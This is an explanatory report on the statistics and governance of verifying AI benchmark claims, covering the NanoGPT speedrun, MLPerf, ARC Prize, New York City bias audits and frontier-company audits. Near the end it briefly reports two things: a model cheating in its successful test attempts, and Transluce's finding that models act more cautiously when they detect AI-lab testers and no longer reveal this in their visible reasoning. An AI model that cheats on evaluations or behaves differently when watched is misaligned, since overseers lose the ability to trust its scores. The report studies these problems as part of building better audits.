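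A 1% threshold protects less well if people try many ideas and submit the one that passes. If 50 programs each had a true average loss of exactly 3.28, there would be a 39% chance that at least one passed. METR points out that failed attempts do not appear in the record, so nobody can correct for them. Prime Intellect, a company that has run AI agents on another track of the speedrun, reports that results there have to clear a statistical noise floor to prevent "seed hacking", or trying different random seeds until one gives a lucky result.

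The contest's other protection is that anyone can read the code behind a record and rerun it on the same kind of hardware. This helps, but it doesn't reliably expose mistakes. An AI system called Station found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that METR says humans had missed for months.

### MLPerf Training

MLPerf Training is a computer industry benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. Companies train a specified model on their own machines and report how long it takes to reach a set quality. MLCommons published the latest round, v6.0, in June 2026 (MLCommons, *CORRECTION*, 2026).

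The organisers, not the companies, decide how many runs a result needs. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, the result is the average of the runs left after dropping the fastest and slowest. The server maker Dell says the v3.0 round required at least 40 runs for medical image segmentation, ten for speech recognition and three for a large language model. Dell attributes such differences to how much the results vary, what each run costs and how likely a run is to reach the target. In the later v5.1 round, the chip maker AMD used ten runs for its result on fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model.

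Dropping the extremes keeps one stalled machine from ruining a result, but it is an odd rule for three runs because only the middle one, the median, remains. If run times follow a bell curve, the median of three runs has a standard error of 0.67 standard deviations, against 0.58 for a plain average. Under the 2026 rules of SPEC, a consortium that publishes tests of computer processors, a tester may run each benchmark three times and report the median, or run it twice and report the slower time. The second option takes fewer runs, but the reported time is about half a standard deviation slower on average, which gives testers a reason to do the third run.

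MLCommons estimates the remaining noise at very roughly ±2.5% for imaging benchmarks and ±5% for the others, in a description that covers an older set of benchmarks. If these are 95% intervals, two independent results need to differ by about 3.5% for imaging benchmarks, or 7% for the others, before the difference is significant. MLPerf publishes the times, but this procedure does not test whether one system is really faster than another. A company can therefore have a valid MLPerf result that is 2% faster than a rival's without any confirmation that its system is faster.

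The scheme is much stricter about submissions that need unusually few examples to reach the target. Training time depends on how fast the machine processes examples and how many the model needs. The second number depends partly on luck and partly on settings that may suit the benchmark and little else. MLCommons therefore has reference runs, and calls their results reference convergence points. If a submission reaches the target in fewer passes through the data than the reference did with the same settings, the organisers increase its time in proportion. For example, if the reference needs ten passes and a submission needs nine passes and 45 minutes, the adjusted time is 50 minutes. They don't reduce the time of a submission that needs more passes than the reference.

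Newer rounds still restrict the settings. AMD reports that in one v5.1 benchmark, companies could tune the batch size, the learning rate and the number of warm-up samples, as long as the result stayed in line with the reference points. For a v6.0 benchmark based on the language model DeepSeek-V3, MLCommons (2026) set a minimum batch size (the number of examples the model processes before each update) of about 15,000 to prevent "hero runs" with tiny batches that nobody would use in real training at that scale. The learning rate must also scale with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large gets twice the learning rate. These rules help make training speeds comparable, just as using the same harness helps make benchmark scores comparable.

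### ARC Prize's verified scores

ARC Prize verifies scores on its own puzzle benchmarks by running the tests itself, on tasks it keeps hidden and with published software and settings. Its verified badge may appear only beside scores from this process. The process gives good protection against a developer choosing a favourable prompt, selecting a subset of tasks or reporting only the best of ten runs.

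It gives weak protection against chance. The policy provides for a single run per score and caps the cost of a run at $10,000. The best GPT-6 Astra results described earlier cost more than that, so the cap must have exceptions or count costs differently. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the hidden set for ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the benchmark, has 120 tasks. If two models scored 64% and 62% on a set of that size, the standard error of the difference would be 4.4 points by Wang's rule. A lead would need to be about 8.6 points to be significant, more than four times the gain in the worked case. Two verified scores 2 points apart accurately record the results of two runs, but they do not show which model is better.

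The policy contains one numerical decision rule, for open-source submissions. ARC Prize accepts a new score only if the system does about equally well on the public and hidden tasks, since a system tailored to the public tasks should do worse on the hidden ones. For ARC-AGI-2, the two scores must be within 3 points of each other. The limit is 10 points for ARC-AGI-1 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3, because their public and hidden sets differ more in difficulty.

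The 3-point limit is smaller than the sampling noise. Suppose the public set also has 120 tasks and an honest system has a true score of 60% on both sets. If the tasks in each set are like independent draws, the difference between the scores has a standard error of 6.3 points, and the system will meet the limit only 36% of the time. A system that is really 5 points better on the public tasks will meet it 27% of the time, so the rule hardly separates the two. These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because ARC Prize has matched the difficulty of the two sets, which should make the scores agree more often. But a limit derived from repeated runs of known honest systems would be easier to defend.

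AI companies also help fund the scheme, and five labs became donors when it launched. ARC Prize's policy bars donors from influencing testing or publication, requires staff with an interest in a lab to withdraw from decisions about it, and requires donations to be disclosed. A panel of outside academics reviews the method but not each result. ARC Prize publishes results within 30 days of finishing the test, or within 30 days of release if the model is not yet public. If a company abandons an unreleased model, this policy never requires its results to be published, so a lab that had several candidates tested could leave the weaker scores unpublished. ARC Prize tries to prevent this by refusing to let labs use its testing as a development tool.

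### New York City's bias audits

The best-known compulsory audit of AI systems, required by New York City's Local Law 144, tests for bias rather than a gain but uses the same statistics. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results.

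The city's rules tell the auditor to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

For example, a tool might screen 1,000 applicants and choose 200 of 500 people (40%) from the group with the highest selection rate and 8 of 25 (32%) from a small group. The impact ratio, the second rate divided by the first, is 0.80. Choosing one more person from the small group would raise it to 0.90, and choosing one fewer would lower it to 0.70. The 95% interval runs from about 0.45 to 1.43, so the tool may be choosing members of the small group less than half as often as members of the first group, or considerably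 more often. At the same selection rates, the small group would have to contain about 210 people for the data to rule out equal treatment.

US employment regulators have long used a rule of thumb that a ratio of selection rates between groups below four-fifths suggests discrimination. If a hiring tool gave everyone the same 40% chance of selection, a group of 25 would still fall below that threshold about 15% of the time. A report that covers several small groups is therefore likely to include at least one low ratio.

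Luck can also distort the comparison in the other direction. If the tool chose 13 of the 25 people in the small group, which also has about a 15% chance, that group's selection rate would become the standard for the other groups. The ratio for the group of 500 would then be 0.77, although its selection rate had not changed.

The rules require no significance test or confidence interval, and they set no minimum ratio for a tool. They let an employer use test data if it has too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, but they do not define that phrase. An auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary still gives the group's size and selection rate. This threshold is a poor test of whether there is enough data. An auditor could omit a group of 1,900 among 100,000 applicants, which is plenty for a precise ratio,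 but would have to calculate a ratio for a group of six among 300.

This simplicity has advantages. Employers can't use an underpowered test to hide a large difference, and anyone can check the division. But when groups are small, the published ratio looks more precise than it is. The rules could require an uncertainty interval beside each ratio without requiring a verdict.

The four schemes give very different answers to the questions a reader should ask of any certificate:

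| Question | NanoGPT speedrun | MLPerf Training | ARC Prize Verified | New York City bias audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the result state? | Time to reach a loss of 3.28 | Time to reach a set quality | Score on hidden tasks | Ratios between groups' selection rates |
| How many runs? | Enough to pass the test on the loss | A minimum for each benchmark | One | None, if past decisions supply the data |
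| What is the decision rule? | p < 0.01 for the loss, none for the time | Convergence check, no test between systems | Agreement limits for open-source submissions, no test between models | None |
| Who sees the system? | Anyone | The company that runs it, with checks on its submission | ARC Prize, usually through the developer's online service | The auditor, with a summary for the public |
| Who pays? | The contributor | The company | ARC Prize, with donations that include AI companies' money | Usually the employer or the tool's seller |

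Of the four schemes, only the speedrun includes a significance test in its rules. It has no legal force, and the models it covers are far too small to sell.

### Audits of whole companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of the most advanced AI developers that cover much more than a score. Outside experts would examine a company's models, computers, security and decision-making together, with access to unpublished information. Many of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI systems, so they have experience of such work and stand to gain from demand for it.

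Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, which they call the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's claims and examines the organisation more broadly. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They recommend level 1 as the starting point for advanced AI generally and level 2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. They do not consider levels 3 and 4 feasible yet.

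These levels grade how much the auditor can see directly rather than take on trust, not how precisely a gain is measured. An auditor with complete access to a company could run each model once on 500 tasks and have only a 15% chance of confirming a true gain of 2 points. An outsider with only a customer account could run each model ten times and learn more about that gain, but would learn nothing about whether the developer had trained on the tasks. A certificate would therefore need to state both the assurance level and the interval around the measured gain.

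Lawmakers have concentrated on who may audit, as in two California bills introduced in 2025. SB 813, in its original form, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. It left the technical standards to those bodies. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. Neither bill, as introduced, set a sample size, an error rate or a margin. It is sensible to leave these out of a statute because the right numbers depend on the claim, but someone else then has to specify them.

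The White House accord of September 2026 is even less specific. The companies that signed it promised internal controls and outside assessment of whether those controls work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess, what independence requires or how conflicts of interest should be handled. Her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may do it. Her objection is still fair, because two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Nothing in her account suggests that the accord sets a statistical standard either, and it would be odd to agree on error rates before agreeing on who counts as an assessor.

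Desai reports that the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, a company that insures and certifies AI agents, now offer a joint service. It combines an accountant's examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Quarterly tests can catch changes that an annual audit would miss. But if each test independently has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a sound agent, that agent has a 19% chance of failing at least once in a year. A contract for repeated testing therefore needs a rule for how to respond to a single failed test, such as a larger retest before anyone withdraws the certificate.

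### Can an auditor be independent?

The audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be agreeable. The company also decides which model the auditor may test, for how long and with what information, as in SecureBio's four-day evaluation of Astra.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, where they would have access like that of the companies' own risk teams and a right to publish. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, by Krywko, reports several objections. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, expects embedded auditors to befriend staff and find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law who also directs a consultancy, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe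 for cultural capture". Both may have a professional interest in how companies buy such work.

Publication is also contested. Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could remove material that is proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards still expects decisions about redaction to be commercial and political. This dispute should be easy to avoid for a claim about a small gain, because the measured gain, its interval, the number of runs and the verdict reveal no trade secrets. The parties can agree before the test that the auditor will publish all four, and a company's refusal to agree would itself be useful information for readers.

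Chiodo also doubts that there are enough qualified people, because he thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. That is a serious obstacle to auditing a whole company, but it matters less for checking a score, which mostly involves running a fixed program thousands of times and reading a sample of the logs.

Even if the auditor is perfectly independent, the tester's apparent identity may affect the score. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but changed who they appeared to be working for. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious and reason at greater length with apparent employees of AI labs. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer models no longer reveal in their visible reasoning that they have recognised the person. Transluce works on evaluating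 AI systems, so it too has a stake in the subject. If the effect is real, a developer who tests under a staff account and an auditor who tests under an audit firm's name could get slightly different scores for that reason alone, and the difference could be as large as the gains being verified.

Even so, outside checks keep finding flaws. Epoch AI noticed that some coding problems were missing from OpenAI's results, and METR found cheating in a model's successful attempts. In the speedrun, a participant showed that four records, including one of his own, had probably missed the target. He was not formally independent and had good reason to keep quiet, but the code was public, the runs were cheap and the rule was exact.

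That example suggests that independence matters most when an audit's conclusion rests on judgement or secret information, as in a review of a company's safety culture, because readers then have to trust the auditor personally. A payer can influence an audit only through choices that someone still has to make, such as how many runs to do, which tasks to exclude, which test to apply and whether to publish. If the parties fix those choices in writing beforehand and other people can repeat the test, it matters less who paid. For audits that do depend on trust in the auditor, the safeguards that Brundage and colleagues recommend include disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit, and a public body that audits the auditors.

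Outside checks may discourage exaggerated claims, because a developer that expects a rerun has a reason not to publish its luckiest score. This effect is harder to show. Epoch AI's comparison of eight models found no large exaggerations, but the developers might have reported their scores honestly even if they hadn't expected a check.

### What a certificate should contain

MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* govern how companies may quote its results. Anyone who compares two results must identify differences in benchmark version, category, number of chips and whether the results are verified, and may not compare an MLPerf result with one from outside the scheme. SPEC's result files list the test's sponsor, the organisation that ran it and the date. A certificate for a small gain needs the same details, plus the statistics that these schemes leave out.

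Here is how one might read in the worked case, if the developer claims a gain of at least 1 point on the 500 tasks and the auditor follows the earlier plan of 23 runs of each model:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The new model solves at least 1 percentage point more of these 500 tasks than the old model |
| Versions | Exact releases of both models, benchmark version 1.0, versions of the harness and grader |
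| Conditions | Reasoning effort, temperature, tools, limits on time, length and memory, the service used, the account type and the test dates |
| Runs | 23 of each model, 23,000 attempts, none discarded, crashes and cheating counted as failures |
| Interval | Gain of 2.1 points, 95% interval from 1.3 to 2.9, covering run-to-run variation only |
| Decision rule | Confirm at 1.7 points or more, contradict at 0.3 or less, otherwise inconclusive, with a 5% risk of error on each side, agreed before the first run |
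| Verdict | Confirmed |
| Expiry | When the developer changes or withdraws either model, when the maintainers correct the tasks, or after 12 months |
| Parties | Who ran the test, who paid, and any other business between them |

The same measurements would give an inconclusive verdict on the claim that the new model is at least 1 point better on tasks of this kind. The standard error for that claim is about 1.05 points because it includes the uncertainty from sampling questions, so the measured gain would have to reach 2.7 points to confirm it. A careful auditor would print this second verdict too, since most customers want to know whether the new model is better on tasks of this kind.

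If the auditor could not reproduce a condition exactly, the certificate should state how much the mismatch might have changed the gain. It should also report what the auditor found in the records, such as how many answers people marked by hand and whether removing faulty tasks changed the verdict. A registration number would let readers look up the developer's other audits of the same claim, including any that failed to confirm it.

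A measurement of two frozen models on a fixed set of tasks does not become less true with age, but it can become less relevant. The developer may change the model without changing its name, or the maintainers may find that 20 of the reference answers were wrong. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them fails. A fixed expiry date is useful as a backup because some changes are never announced, but a certificate with 11 months left is of no use to a customer who is already using a different model.

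Most people will see only one line about the verification, in an advertisement or on a product page, so the certificate should include the sentence that the developer may quote. In the worked case, it could be: "An outside test confirmed a gain of at least 1 point on 500 coding tasks (measured gain 2.1 points, 95% interval 1.3 to 2.9)." If the verdict is inconclusive, the sentence should include the word "inconclusive" and the interval.
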